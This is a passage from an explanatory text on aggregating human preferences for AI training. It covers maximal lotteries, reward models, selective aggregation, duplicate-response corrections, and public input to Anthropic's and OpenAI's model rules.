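When a developer cares about average utility but sees only comparisons, maximal lotteries have a better worst-case guarantee than reward-based training. Halpern and colleagues report this result for annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a parameter η that measures how reliably they pick the better response. For large η, the best possible average utility is at most about η/2 times what a maximal lottery achieves, and no rule based on one comparison per person has a better guarantee. For reward-based training, the factor can reach at least about η.

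The obvious drawback is that users can get different answers to the same question. One person who asks about a drug might be told the full dose, while another is given no number. This inconsistency may be fine for poems, but it is hard to defend when one of the answers is dangerous.

How a developer counts annotators who are undecided between x and y can also change how often the lottery picks z. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, and only 11 of 100 annotators have a view on x against y. The lead of x over y is 9 percentage points if the undecided stay in the total and 82 points if the developer drops them. With leads of 30 points on both other pairs, the model picks z 13% of the time in the first case and 58% in the second, although nobody's opinion of z has changed.

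### Leaving disputed pairs unranked

A developer could also leave disagreements unresolved. The 2025 paper *Selective Preference Aggregation* proposes ranking one option above another only when a chosen share of people agree. If that share is 80%, the nine members' preferences give no ranking of x, y and z, since the largest majority is 78%. Like the unanimity rule, the method can still rule out an option that everyone ranks last.

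| Method | Result for the nine members |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry training on all answers | x first with 11 wins, y and z tied with 8 each |
| Bradley–Terry training on majority labels | Three-way tie |
| Heitzig's rule | Only x acceptable |
| Maximal lottery | x 33%, y 11%, z 56% |
| Selective aggregation at 80% | No ranking |

Selective aggregation shows the developer where people disagree, but the model still has to respond to users. A reward model trained only on the agreed pairs will still score the responses in disputed pairs, and it will rank them unless their scores happen to be equal. The developer would have to keep the list of disputed pairs and use another rule for them, such as asking the user.

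Undecided people count against agreement here, as they do under absolute majority, so the group of 100 with 89 undecided would leave x and y unranked.

### Near-duplicate responses

In training, the options can be copies of one another, as the voters could be in the previous section. Annotators usually compare responses that developers have sampled from a language model, which may express one answer in many slightly different ways.

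Suppose 100 annotators compare three responses. They prefer x to y by 60 to 40, x to z by 60 to 40, and y to z by 75 to 25. The Borda count gives x 120 wins and y 115. Now the developer adds a paraphrase of z, which annotators judge exactly as they judged z. Response x gains another 60 wins and y another 75, so y now leads by 190 to 180. The annotators still prefer x to y, but y beats z by more than x does, and z now counts twice. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions as implicit rules for combining preferences. In this example, the rule's result depends on how many versions of the same response the language model generated.

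Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses closer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. In the example, z and its paraphrase would each get about half of z's original weight, which would put x back in first place. The corrected loss also includes a small penalty on large scores. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, under this loss, adding a close enough copy barely changes any response's score.

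The correction depends on how the developer measures distance between responses, and its guarantee assumes that people's preferences change gradually with that distance. Two answers about a drug dose may differ only in the position of a decimal point, with one safe and the other dangerous. If the measure treats them as near-duplicates, the method will too. Maximal lotteries need no correction for exact copies, but near-copies can change the lottery no matter how similar the responses are.

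### Public input to developers' rules

Developers also write rules for their models' behaviour, and these can guide training directly. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares responses according to a written list of principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody still has to combine people's views on what the principles should be.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write such a list. They used Polis, a website where participants vote on short statements and can add their own. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, so people without a view did not have to invent one. Polis found two groups with different opinions, though most statements had wide support.

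The organisers chose statements by multiplying each one's rates of agreement in the different groups. With two groups, a statement that 70% of each group supports scores 0.49, while one with 90% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.45. Passes count in the total, so an undecided participant lowers a statement's score as much as an opponent does. This method excluded most statements that divided the groups. The resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility.

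As an experiment, Anthropic trained one model on the public list and another on its own. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public list showed less social bias. Anthropic did not adopt the whole public list for its products, but it added a principle about respecting the rights of people with disabilities when it released Claude 3 in 2024. Anthropic's staff wrote the much longer constitution published in January 2026 and sought comments from outside experts.

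OpenAI first funded outside experiments, granting $100,000 to each of ten teams in 2023. In August 2025, it published its own study, in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked alternative responses to prompts on contested subjects. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and reported that the two largely agreed. It used the disagreements to draft changes to the document, then adopted some and rejected others.

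In both cases, the organisers decided whom to ask. Anthropic's participants could add statements, but the organisers wrote the initial ones, removed some submissions and chose the rule for combining votes. OpenAI chose the prompts and the responses, and its staff decided which changes to make. Participants could influence the rules but could not overrule either company, even if they all agreed.
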